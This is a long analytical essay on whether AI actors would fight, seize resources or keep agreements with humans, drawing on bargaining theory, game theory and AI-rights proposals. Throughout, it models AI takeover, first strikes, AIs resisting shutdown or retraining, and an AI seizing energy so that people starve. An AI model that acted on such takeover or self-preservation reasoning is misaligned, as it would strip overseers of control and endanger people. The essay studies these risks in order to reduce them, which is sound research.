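### The bargaining range

Both sides can still gain from peace without a court, because fighting is wasteful. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two countries go to war when both would be better off agreeing to the likely result without fighting.

Suppose people and an AI actor are dividing all the world's resources. A fight would destroy 20% of them, and the winner would take the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, each expects half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40%. These divisions form the bargaining range, in which the AI actor gets between 40% and 60%. The range is 20 percentage points wide because that is the share the fight would destroy.

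| AI actor's odds of winning | AI actor expects from a fight | Humans expect from a fight | What humans might keep in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 70% | 56% | 24% | 24% to 44% |
| 90% | 72% | 8% | 8% to 28% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% to 20% |

As the AI actor's odds of winning rise, the range of deals both sides would accept stays just as wide but shifts towards leaving humans with nothing. Even an AI actor that was certain to win would accept a peace that left people up to 20%, because it would lose that much by fighting. But it would also accept a peace that left them almost nothing, and a good negotiator would push for that.

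The table doesn't include legal ownership. If people own 99% of everything, the AI actor owns 1%, and each side has an even chance of winning, the AI actor expects to end up with 40% after a fight. People would have to give it at least another 39% to keep the peace. Their legal ownership helps them only if it changes the odds of winning or the losses from a fight, for instance if other AI actors would help defend it.

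Who bears the cost of fighting also matters. In Fearon's example, two players share $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Each expects $30 from fighting, so each could keep up to $70 in a peaceful deal. If the fight instead costs the AI actor $1 and the humans $39, the total cost and the width of the bargaining range stay the same. But the AI actor now expects $49 from fighting, so the humans can keep at most $51. Heavy human losses give the AI actor no reason to hold back unless it cares about them. If its weapons harmed people but left machines and buildings intact, the bargaining range could be wide and still give people little protection.

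Privateers, who had government licences to capture enemy merchant ships in wartime, made bargains of this kind. Sailing a captured ship to a friendly port took time and crew, and someone might recapture it on the way. So privateers often sold a ship back to its captain on the spot for a signed promise of ransom and a hostage. Both sides did better than if the privateer had kept or sunk the ship. The merchants still lost a lot of money, and the bargain made privateering more profitable.

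### Wrong estimates and first strikes

Disagreement about the odds of winning a conflict can prevent a bargain. Suppose a conflict would destroy 20% of the resources, and the AI actor thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, while people put their own chance at 60%. The AI actor will insist on at least 60% of the resources and people on at least 48%, which adds up to 108%, so no division satisfies both. At this level of destruction, that happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

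The two sides could compare their evidence, but each has reason to hide some of it. In Fearon's example, Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, but they couldn't explain how they planned to win without helping Russia stop them. An AI actor that had found a flaw in people's defences would be in the same position, because describing the flaw would let people fix it.

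Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), thinks such failures are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same information differently.

Better information doesn't always prevent a fight, though. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) notes that Britain made larger and larger concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, then decided to fight as it became more confident that he wanted more than it was willing to give. Similarly, a reliable method for reading an AI actor's goals could reassure people or convince them to attack.

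A large advantage from striking first can also make peace unstable, even when both sides know the odds. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, and fighting destroys a fifth of the resources. The attacker can expect 56% of the original resources. No division gives both sides 56%, so at least one of them always wants to attack. If attacking first gave only a 60% chance of winning, the attacker would expect 48%, and an even split would hold. A promise to cooperate as long as the other side does won't help the gunslingers, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate.

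### Promises that become worth breaking

Bargaining can fail even if both sides know everything and neither gains by attacking first, because one side may not keep the deal. Powell illustrates this with a dispute over something that can't be split. If people and an AI actor both wanted the only power station in a region, they could draw lots, giving each side the same chance of winning as it would have in a fight. Before the draw, both would prefer this to fighting because it avoids the destruction. But the loser would still have its weapons and might refuse to hand over the station.

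This is a commitment problem, meaning that a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later gain by breaking. The problem is most severe when one side is quickly getting stronger. Suppose people and an AI actor share one unit of resources in each period, such as a year's output. Both discount the future by a factor of 0.9 per period, so a unit next period is worth 0.9 now, a unit the period after is worth 0.81, and the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A fight permanently destroys 20% of the stream and gives the rest to the winner. The AI actor's chance of winning is 50% now and will be 90% from the next period onwards.

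If people fight now, they have an even chance of winning a stream worth 8:

0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.0

If they keep the peace, the AI actor can soon expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per period from a fight, so it will refuse any deal that gives it less. That leaves at most 0.28 per period for people. The best they can hope for is the whole unit in the current period, while the AI actor is still relatively weak, and 0.28 in every period afterwards:

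1 + 0.9 × 0.28 × 10 = 3.52

This is less than 4.0, so people do better by attacking now, even on the most generous terms they can expect.

The AI actor loses from this too. It expects only 4.0 from a fight now, so it would promise people 0.45 per period forever to avoid one. The promise would be worth 4.5 to people, and the AI actor would keep 5.5. But once its chance of winning reaches 90%, a fight is worth 7.2 to it, so it can demand a better deal or attack. People can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise, and the deal fails without anyone being malicious or misinformed.

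Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. Here the saving is 10 − 8 = 2. The shift is the discounted amount the AI actor can secure by force next period minus the amount it can secure now, or 0.9 × 7.2 − 4.0 = 2.48. The shift is larger than the saving, so bargaining breaks down, though fairly small changes to the example would reverse this result.

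| Version of the example | Humans expect from fighting now | Most that humans can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.00 | 3.52 |
| AI actor's odds rise to 80% instead of 90% | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| A fight destroys 25% instead of 20% | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| Odds rise to 90% in four equal steps, one each period | 4.00 | 5.28 |

The last row is the most encouraging. The AI actor ends up just as strong, but people can take larger shares while it catches up, and each step is too small to justify a fight. This supports slowing down sudden jumps in AI power, even if the final balance will be the same. Goldstein expects commitment problems between humans and AIs partly because AI capabilities could increase quickly and discontinuously.

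In this model, patience makes conflict more likely. At a discount factor of 0.9, the AI actor's odds have to rise by more than 33 points before people prefer to fight. If people and the AI actor cared about the distant future almost as much as the present, a rise of just over 25 points would be enough, because people would lose more by accepting a permanently weak position.

The case for attacking also depends on victory being permanent. If people defeated one AI actor and a company built another a few years later, winning would be worth much less than in the example. People would also lose any gains they had expected from trading with the first actor.

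A party may also go to war to avoid having to stay armed. If the two sides had to spend 30% of all resources on weapons every period to deter each other, only 70% would be left to share. After a fight, 80% would be left, and the winner might no longer need the weapons. Powell treats this as a separate reason for war, because fighting once may use up fewer resources than deterring an enemy indefinitely.

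### Fear on both sides

An AI actor that understood this example would expect people to attack it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or attack it first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would gain by fighting people who trusted it, conflict is the only stable outcome. If it would lose, trust and cooperation are stable, but conflict may be stable too if the AI does better by resisting an attack than by submitting to one. Each side would then fight because it expected the other to, although both would prefer peace.

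People could try to reassure the AI by promising never to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein doubt the AI could rely on such a promise as it became more capable, and the example shows why people might want to break the promise.

Uncertainty can make peace easier in this case. Suppose the AI actor's odds might rise to 90% or might stay at 50%, and people could keep up to 0.6 per period if they stayed at 50%. People would then prefer to fight now only if they thought the rise was more than about 83% likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a similar argument about rival countries. It examines whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't overpower them if AI gave it the means. If the adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain that power and want to use it, reassuring them would be hard, though perhaps feasible with a lot of policy work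 and some technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, weaker reassurance might be enough to stop them from attacking first.

AI systems may have ways to commit themselves that countries lack. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions interpretability tools, which examine a system's inner workings and might let others verify a commitment. An AI could also leave later decisions to a successor trained to follow particular rules. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, an AI actor could solve the problem by proving that it would always accept 0.55 per period. But people would need to be sure that it couldn't retrain itself after its odds improved, which is hard to check in a system that is already stronger than its inspectors.

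### The price of restraint

Another approach is to pay an AI not to attempt a takeover. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, begins by showing how expensive this could be. Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips, and twice as many resources make twice as many paperclips. It is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average result, so a 50% chance of everything is worth as much to it as half of everything for certain. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources. (In the earlier example an even chance was worth only 40%, because the fight destroyed a fifth of the prize.)

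A payment that large creates other problems. An AI that received half of everything might soon be able to seize the rest. Powell describes the same difficulty in disputes over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, where a concession makes the other side stronger and leads to further demands. Conceding computing power to an AI could have the same effect. The AI might also doubt that people would ever hand over half of the universe, in which case even a sincere offer wouldn't stop it from rebelling.

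Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about resources, so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It would also have little reason to gamble on a takeover, because it would get little extra value from the enormous prize.

The suggested formula for how much the AI values wealth of *w* dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which starts at 0 when the AI has nothing and approaches 1 as it gets richer. A 50% chance of owning the universe is therefore worth about 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. For the promise to be worth more than 0.5, the value of the payment must be above 0.98, which takes about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to paying about 10 cents a day.

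If the AI trusted people more, the price would be lower still. With a 99% chance that people keep their word, the same formula gives these prices:

| AI's odds of a successful takeover | Share of everything a risk-neutral AI would want | Payment a risk-averse AI would want |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5% | $70 |
| 90% | 90.9% | $240 |
| 98% | 99.0% | $460 |
| 99% or more | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

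A small payment is enough to persuade a risk-averse AI not to attempt a takeover, as long as its chance of succeeding is lower than the chance that people will pay. Once its chance of succeeding is higher, no payment is large enough. People's reputation for keeping promises therefore matters more than the generosity of their offer. Forethought argues that small payments help build that reputation, because the AI knows people can easily afford them.

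The AI doesn't have to be so risk-averse. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, it would be almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it would take ordinary business risks much as a risk-neutral AI would. In the case with a 51% chance of payment, its price would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks a day of superintelligent work would be worth much more than that. But if copies of the AI didn't care about each other's pay, each would need its own wage.

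Risk aversion could also help with the commitment problem. If the AI actor whose odds rise to 90% would be content with 0.1 per period, because more would be of little use to it, it would have no reason to break a promise to leave people 0.9. Peace could then be worth up to 9.1 to people, compared with 4.0 for attacking first. People would still have to know that the AI actor was risk-averse and would stay that way. Forethought is cautiously optimistic about training AI to be risk-averse, partly because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately.

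Too much risk aversion would cause a different problem, because the AI would favor small thefts that are almost sure to succeed. Forethought gives the example of an AI that can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The AI with the original formula cooperates, but a much more risk-averse one steals the $10. At the plant, such an AI actor might never fight the town but still dump a little waste into the river every night if it was almost sure to get away with it. Paying it not to take over wouldn't stop the dumping. The town would still need inspectors and a court, but an AI actor unwilling to risk a fight would at least have reason to obey them.

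None of this works on an AI actor that is almost certain to win. Forethought accepts this and suggests making deals with weaker AIs first, which could reveal whether they were misaligned and help align their successors. If an AI actor reached that level of power without sharing human goals, paying it a wage would no longer restrain it. It might still leave people's property alone if it expected to gain more from years of trade, or feared setting a precedent that a stronger AI could later use against it.

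## Would gains from trade make AIs keep their agreements?

An AI actor that could win a fight might still prefer to trade, because a defeated partner has nothing more to sell. Salib and Goldstein base their case for AI rights on this idea. They begin with a game in which humans and AIs can only attack or ignore each other, then add trade to see whether it prevents conflict.

### Why both sides attack

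The game treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. An attack is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so switching an AI off or retraining it counts as an attack by humans. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of value.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

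The AIs do better by attacking, whatever they expect humans to do. If they expect humans to leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving humans alone. If they expect humans to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by leaving humans alone. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

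The payoffs assume that the winner can use whatever the loser would have used, that fighting destroys part of it, and that attacking is better than being attacked. Much of the motive to attack comes from current law. A company gets far less from an AI that shares 40% of its goals than from one that shares 80%, so it will want to replace the first with the second. If the first AI resists, police and courts will side with the company. That AI therefore has reason to see humans in general, not only its owner, as opponents.

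Salib and Goldstein apply the game only to AIs of moderate power. A weak AI would lose a fight, and an overwhelmingly strong one could win with almost no losses, so neither faces the dilemma in the table.

### Contracts small enough to enforce

A contract in which each side promises not to attack would fail because contracts rely on the victim of a breach being able to sue. In Salib and Goldstein's example of an ordinary sale, buyer and seller each end up with 3 if the sale goes through and 1 if it doesn't. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller can cheat the buyer in the same way. Both foresee this, so they don't trade. With a court, the victim can sue, and each side ends up with 2 after damages and legal costs. That is less than the 3 from an honest sale, so both keep their word.

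Courts could not enforce a peace contract between humans and AIs, because breaking it could destroy the court or, if humans deleted the AI, the party that would sue.

If either side broke an everyday contract, such as a swap of computing time for a vaccine, the courts would still be open the next day to enforce it. The same is true of the town's deal with the plant about the river, which is also small. It might not be true of a deal about the whole atmosphere, because breaking that deal could do enough damage to shut the courts down.

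The law could guarantee an AI's survival instead of relying on contracts. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI permanent ownership of the computers it needs and of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It argues that violent takeover would then be an inefficient strategy, but also raises the objection that an AI with these rights might not stay loyal.

Salib and Goldstein test a weaker guarantee, under which owners can't delete an AI but can still make it work for them. The AIs get 1,500 and the humans 3,500. The AIs obey because fighting would bring them only 1,000, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But this peace is fragile, because if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to divide. No division could then give the AIs more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting and humans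 more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Whatever the AIs gain from the guarantee also comes out of the humans' share, so humans always have a reason to withdraw it, whereas trade can give the AIs more without giving humans less.

### How trade overtakes an attack

Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would rather keep trading than seize "the limited value that exists today." An attack is worth 5,000 and a single trade only 3, but an attack ends the game, while the two sides can trade again the next day. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001 from trade.

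| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

There is evidence that trade has made people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis offered the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. There are well-known exceptions, such as Britain and Germany, which traded heavily until they went to war in 1914. An AI actor might also be able to manufacture replacements for its trading partners, which the people in these studies couldn't do.

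In *44*, an interview with Salib for the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) raised the worry that trade could help an AI prepare for war. If someone pays an AI in advance with computer chips, the AI could use them to get better at fighting and then never do the work. Salib was moderately worried about this, but noted that the United States buys Guatemala's coffee even though it could easily seize the country's natural resources. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because American voters and other countries also restrain the United States, and an AI might not face similar restraints.

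Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might use its earnings to become strong enough to attack safely. They reply that without rights the two sides would fight anyway, so rights can at worst delay the fight, though the delay could make it deadlier. This reply depends on the prisoner's dilemma in the first table. They acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, and under some of them peace could last without rights. In those cases, rights that made an AI richer could cause a war that would not otherwise have happened.

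### How patient would both sides have to be?

The figure of 1,667 rounds treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting for simplicity and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But sometimes no number of rounds is enough. With a discount factor of δ per round, trading forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000 in total, however long it lasts, so an attack worth 5,000 is always better. Trade is better only if 3 ÷ (1 − δ) is greater than 5,000, so δ must exceed 0.9994. At 0.9995, trade is worth 6,000 if it never ends, but it must last 3,583 rounds to be worth more than 5,000.

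How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade.

| One round of trade every | Highest yearly discount rate at which trade beats attack |
|---|---|
| Day | 24% |
| Week | 3.2% |
| Month | 0.7% |
| Year | 0.06% |

With daily rounds, each side earns 1,095 a year, more than a fifth of what an attack would bring, and even a fairly impatient AI actor would keep trading. With yearly rounds, each side earns 3 a year, and an AI actor with almost any impatience would do better by attacking. The argument therefore holds only if the yearly gains from trade are large compared with what an attacker could take.

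The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping forever each round, each side can expect to earn only 3,000 from trade, even if it values the future as much as the present. Trade is worth more than an attack only if that chance is below 1 in 1,667.

Greater patience may even make an attack more attractive. Salib and Goldstein's attacker receives 5,000 once, but an AI actor that seized a power station could use it every year. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* models an AI that earns one unit a round and faces a 1% chance each round that humans will shut it down. If it takes over, it incurs a one-off cost and then keeps earning without that risk. At a discount factor of 0.99, cooperation is worth about 50 units and takeover is worth 99 minus the cost, so the AI attacks if the cost is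 less than about 49. A less patient AI, with a discount factor of 0.9, never attacks, because cooperation is worth 9.2 units and takeover at most 9.

This model exaggerates the temptation, because takeover always succeeds and there are no gains from trade to lose. To add trade to the model, suppose an AI actor earns 3 a round by trading with humans. If it could earn 5 a round from their resources after seizing them, a sufficiently patient AI actor would attack, even if it lost a lot in the fight. With a one-off loss of 1,000, it would attack at any discount factor above 0.998. If the seized resources would earn it only 2 a round, it would never attack. So whether patience helps depends on whether humans are worth more to the AI actor as trading partners than their resources would be without them.

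### The three-round proof

In an appendix, Salib and Goldstein work through a version of the game with smaller numbers and only three rounds. A side that attacks while the other doesn't gets 10, and if both attack, each gets 2. Each round of honest trade gives each side 4, for a total of 12 over three rounds. They conclude that both sides will trade, since 12 is more than 10.

This is surprising, because they say elsewhere that peace requires a game with no fixed last round. When both sides know which round is last, each would normally attack in it because it has no future trade to lose. The three-round game avoids this because an attacker's total is always 10, even if it has already earned 8 from trade, so attacking in effect forfeits those earnings.

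If an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, attacking in the third round would bring 18 instead of 12, so both sides would plan to attack then. Knowing this, each would do better to attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first. An AI that had already used its computing time, or people who had already received their vaccine, would hardly lose those benefits by attacking. The appendix also leaves out discounting, so it doesn't address the problem of patience.

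### Two stable outcomes

Suppose trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side. Peace is then stable, because neither side gains by attacking a partner who wants to trade. But war is also stable, because an AI actor that expects humans to attack gets nothing by trading and 1,000 by attacking first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other will turn up.

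Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to trade because the payoff from trade is so much larger. They add that trade is risk-dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to trade or attack. Against such an opponent, attacking brings an average of 3,000 and trading brings half of what trade is worth, so trade has to be worth more than 6,000, not just 5,000, to be risk-dominant. A player who thinks an attack is more likely than that needs a larger gain from trade.

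| Value of continued trade to each side | Trading is better if the chance of being attacked is below |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 5,500 | 33% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |
| 50,000 | 98% |

In the three-round game, trading and attacking both bring an average payoff of 6 when the other side is equally likely to trade or attack. Trade therefore doesn't quite meet the test for risk dominance, although Salib and Goldstein describe it as risk-dominant in that game.

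Salib and Goldstein argue that AI rights would matter even if the payoffs already favoured trade, because individual judges, police officers and companies follow the written law. A judge won't enforce an AI's contract just because humanity as a whole would gain from it. Rights would also give AIs evidence that humans intend to trade. This evidence would be strongest if humans granted the rights early, while they could still make AIs work for nothing, because people who planned to attack later would have little reason to give up that profit. The laws against AI personhood in Tennessee and elsewhere give AIs evidence that humans don't intend to trade.

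They would therefore grant rights as soon as AIs can benefit from using them. They answer the worry that this would be hard to undo by saying that people would probably unite to override the rights if AIs did something terrifying. That may reassure people, but if one AI's attack would lead them to revoke every AI's rights, each of the other AIs has to consider striking before that happens.

### The lawyer and the accountant

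So far, trade has been worth 3 a round to the AIs. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why an AI that was better than people at every task would still pay them for some work. Their example is a lawyer called Alice and an accountant called Betty.

Alice earns $1,000 an hour from her clients. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Alice has the absolute advantage because she does the job with less effort, but Betty has the comparative advantage because she gives up less to do it.

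An AI whose main goal is to find prime numbers would never run out of work, because there are infinitely many. It could use some of its computing power to steer a robot that maintains its servers, but it would then find fewer primes. It might prefer to have people maintain the servers in exchange for something they want, perhaps the formula for a vaccine. The better it gets at finding primes, the more primes it gives up by doing anything else, so a more capable AI could gain more from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein draw on *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, in which the economist Noah Smith makes a similar argument about human jobs.

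People might also keep an absolute advantage at a few tasks. Human hands may remain better than robots at some delicate work, and AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer that humans do certain jobs. Salib and Goldstein don't expect such advantages to last forever. People could also sell land and other resources, but after that they would have only their work to trade.

### When people use what the AI needs

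Comparative advantage stops helping people if keeping them alive uses up the resource that limits the AI. Suppose a robot needs two hours on the AI's best chips and one unit of energy to do a day's server maintenance. A person can do the same work without the chips but needs ten units of energy a day to live, including food and heating.

| Situation | Value of a chip-hour | Value of a unit of energy | Cost of using the robot | Cost of keeping a person alive |
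|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | 20 | 1 | 41 | 10 |
| Chips are scarce and the AI is more capable | 200 | 1 | 401 | 10 |
| Energy is scarce | 1 | 20 | 22 | 200 |
| Both are plentiful | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Any daily wage between 10 and 41 benefits both sides when chips are scarce, but when energy is scarce, the robot is far cheaper than the person. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark."

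They hope that a very capable AI would end the energy shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, so that chips would again be what limits it. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever*, a later conversation about their work, they also doubt that anyone could monopolise the energy from swarms of solar collectors in space, because newcomers could always add more. But an AI that wants endless prime numbers would always value more energy if it could turn that energy into more chips and more primes. People are safer if the resource that limits an AI is one they don't need, such as specialised chips.

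### Copies and the cost of living

Alice has to choose between her clients and her tax return because she can't work on both at once. An AI can copy itself and do both. Salib and Goldstein agree that copying removes the limit on the AI's time, but point out that every copy needs hardware and electricity. Critics reply that the AI can manufacture hardware. A chip-hour can stay worth 20 only while the AI can't produce another for less. In the last row of the table, chips have become cheap and the robot costs 5 a day to use, so the AI would pay a person at most 5.

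The person still has a comparative advantage, and the AI would hire him for 4, but he needs 10 to live. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that this could happen on a large scale. Automation has so far created at least as many opportunities as it destroyed, but an AI that could do all human work could also do any new jobs that appeared. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives the example of horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Comparative advantage likewise doesn't guarantee enough jobs for everyone, or that those jobs will pay enough.

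The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful. One commenter replies that if robots cost a twentieth as much as human workers, any company that kept its human staff would go out of business. People might keep their jobs by accepting a twentieth of their old pay, but few could live on it.

Hiring people may also take AIs more effort than doing the work themselves. Filan suggested that an advanced AI's server racks might be so intricate that explaining which parts to clean, and with which brush, would take longer than doing the job. Salib agreed that transaction costs could prevent trade in this way. He also agreed that a large oversupply of workers could push wages almost to zero.

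The paper gives some reasons to expect a better outcome. If AIs were expensive to hire, people would still have plenty of work to do for each other. As AI made most goods cheaper, people might also spend a larger share of their income on things that still needed human work, much as farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy when they became more efficient. In *Liberalism Forever*, Salib and Goldstein treat inequality as a problem with a known solution, which is to tax some people and give the money to others.

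Taxes could keep the person in the example alive, but they wouldn't give the AI a reason to leave him in peace. If both resources are plentiful, he uses energy worth 10 to the AI and does work worth 5. The AI gains more by trading with him than by ignoring him, but it would gain even more by taking his energy, unless it would lose too much in the fight. Comparative advantage shows only that trade is better than no trade. The AI does better by trading than by stealing only if his work is worth more to it than everything it could take from him. This holds when chips are scarce, because he saves the AI 41 and uses only 10.

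Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could keep human work valuable by forbidding AIs to improve at tasks that humans still do better. But an AI would obey such a law only while it had reason to fear the courts, and in their model much of that reason is the trade it would lose. The rule might slow the decline of human work, but it would be unlikely to keep the peace once people had little to offer in trade.

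Peace could fail before that point. Salib told Filan that if both sides could foresee that trade would stop being worthwhile on some date soon, they would expect to fight then, so they would fight now. Peace therefore depends on the end of trade not being obvious. Filan asked whether researchers should then avoid studying the question. Salib thought it was probably better, on balance, to know more, because people could use the knowledge to keep trade going for longer. For example, they might give an AI rights on condition that it accepted rules to slow down AI progress.

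### What a useful town can expect

The same reasoning applies to damage much smaller than a war. Suppose the townspeople downstream of the plant maintain the AI actor's servers, and their work is worth 300 a year more to it than it pays them. Polluting the river would save the AI actor 60 but make a third of the workers too ill to work, which would cost it 100, so it runs the plant cleanly without any payment or court order. If their work were worth only 90 more than their wages, their illness would cost it 30, and it would pollute, even though the harm to the town would still be 150.

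The AI actor takes account of the harm only as far as the harm reduces its own gains from trade. It has a reason to keep its workers healthy, but not to protect the fishing, or the children and retired people who don't work for it. It has little reason to protect even its workers' health if it can easily hire replacements from the next town.

Trade can also make the AI actor keep a promise about the river. Suppose the plant holds the right to discharge, and the town pays 105 at the start of each year for clean water. The AI actor could take the money and pollute, but the town would then stop paying, so the AI actor would get 105 once instead of a profit of 45 every year. Keeping the promise is better if 45 ÷ (1 − δ) is greater than 105, which is true for any discount factor δ above about 0.57. This threshold is far easier to meet than the 0.9994 for a takeover, because cheating on one small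 deal brings much less. The town doesn't need a court, provided it can tell whether the water is clean and the AI actor can't just take its money.

A town that has nothing the AI actor wants to buy is in a much weaker position. Its residents can't punish pollution by refusing to work, and the AI actor loses no trade if they fall ill or leave. Other AIs needn't lose anything either. Filan (2026), in *48*, the interview with Guive Assadi, suggested that AIs could keep respecting the property of everyone who still did useful work and exclude only those who didn't. Salib and Goldstein accept that private law rights would do little good once people had nothing to offer. The AI actor could then poison the river without losing trade, and if it would lose little in a fight, it could take the town's land as well.

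## Would AIs respect human property to protect their own?

Even when a town has nothing to sell, the AI actor upstream might leave its land alone if taking it would make everyone's property less secure, including the AI actor's own. Salib and Goldstein's argument fails once human labour is worthless to AIs, but this one might still hold.

### From good values to good law

In *Prefer law to values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson responded to a workshop where about two dozen experts had mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell and cares much more about familiar people, low prices and safety from theft than about the inhabitants' values. If the robots applied the same law to people as to themselves, he argued, people could live comfortably on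 their savings, however strange the world the robots made.

Hanson said little about why powerful robots would obey that law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests a reason, treating law as a very large group's commitment to side with whoever is under attack. Would-be looters have to persuade a majority to change sides at the same time, and anyone they approach may report them. Even if they succeed, they belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, and many of them could be in the next minority.

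Matthew Barnett argues that newer models will make older AIs obsolete, so an AI that expects to live on its savings one day has reason to oppose a norm that lets the productive rob the unproductive. Police and courts can deal with one AI that robs one person, he says, but a norm against robbery is needed to stop AIs from robbing people collectively.

Even a small risk of being robbed later could deter AI actors from seizing human property. Suppose ten AI actors own 9 units of wealth each and people own 10 in total. If the AI actors seize the human property and share it equally, each has 10. But if the seizure creates a chance *q* that others will later take everything from any one of them, each can expect to keep only 10 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 9 if *q* is above 10%. If people owned 1% of all wealth, a chance of just over 1% would be enough. With equal AI actors, the added risk only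 has to exceed the human share of wealth, so people who own less are less tempting to rob. This leaves out the costs of fighting and economic disruption, which would make looting even less attractive. It also assumes that robbing people would put AIs in danger, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

### Alaska and the focal point

Assadi gives the fullest version of the argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He asks why the rest of America doesn't take Alaska's property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding the federal government's share. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to allow it, and they would win a war against Alaska. He accepts that other Americans' concern for Alaskans is part of the explanation, but he thinks the biggest reason is that taking everything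 from one group would destroy trust in property and cause an economic catastrophe.

The example doesn't really show which reason stops people from taking the money. Shared equally, $1 trillion would give every other American about $3,000, once, so even a fairly weak reason would be enough to stop them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* notes a similar difficulty with the elderly and the left-handed. Most people don't want to rob them, so their safety is poor evidence that law protects people. Hated minorities and certain foreigners are a better test, and the essay tentatively concludes that law usually protects them to some extent.

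Assadi calls secure property a focal point in a coordination game, a situation in which each player mainly wants to do what the others do. A focal point is an option that stands out enough for people to expect each other to choose it. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate, many chose Grand Central Terminal.

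Suppose AI actors must decide whether to defend human owners or loot them. An AI actor loses 10 if it ends up on the losing side, and each looter gains 1 if the looting succeeds.

| | Most others defend owners | Most others loot |
|---|---|---|
| This AI actor defends owners | 0 | −10 |
| This AI actor loots | −10 | +1 |

If each AI actor expects the others to defend human owners, it does better by defending them too, even if it has no affection for people and never trades with them. But looting is also stable once all the AIs expect it, so existing property titles protect people only while they remain the obvious rule for the AIs to agree on.

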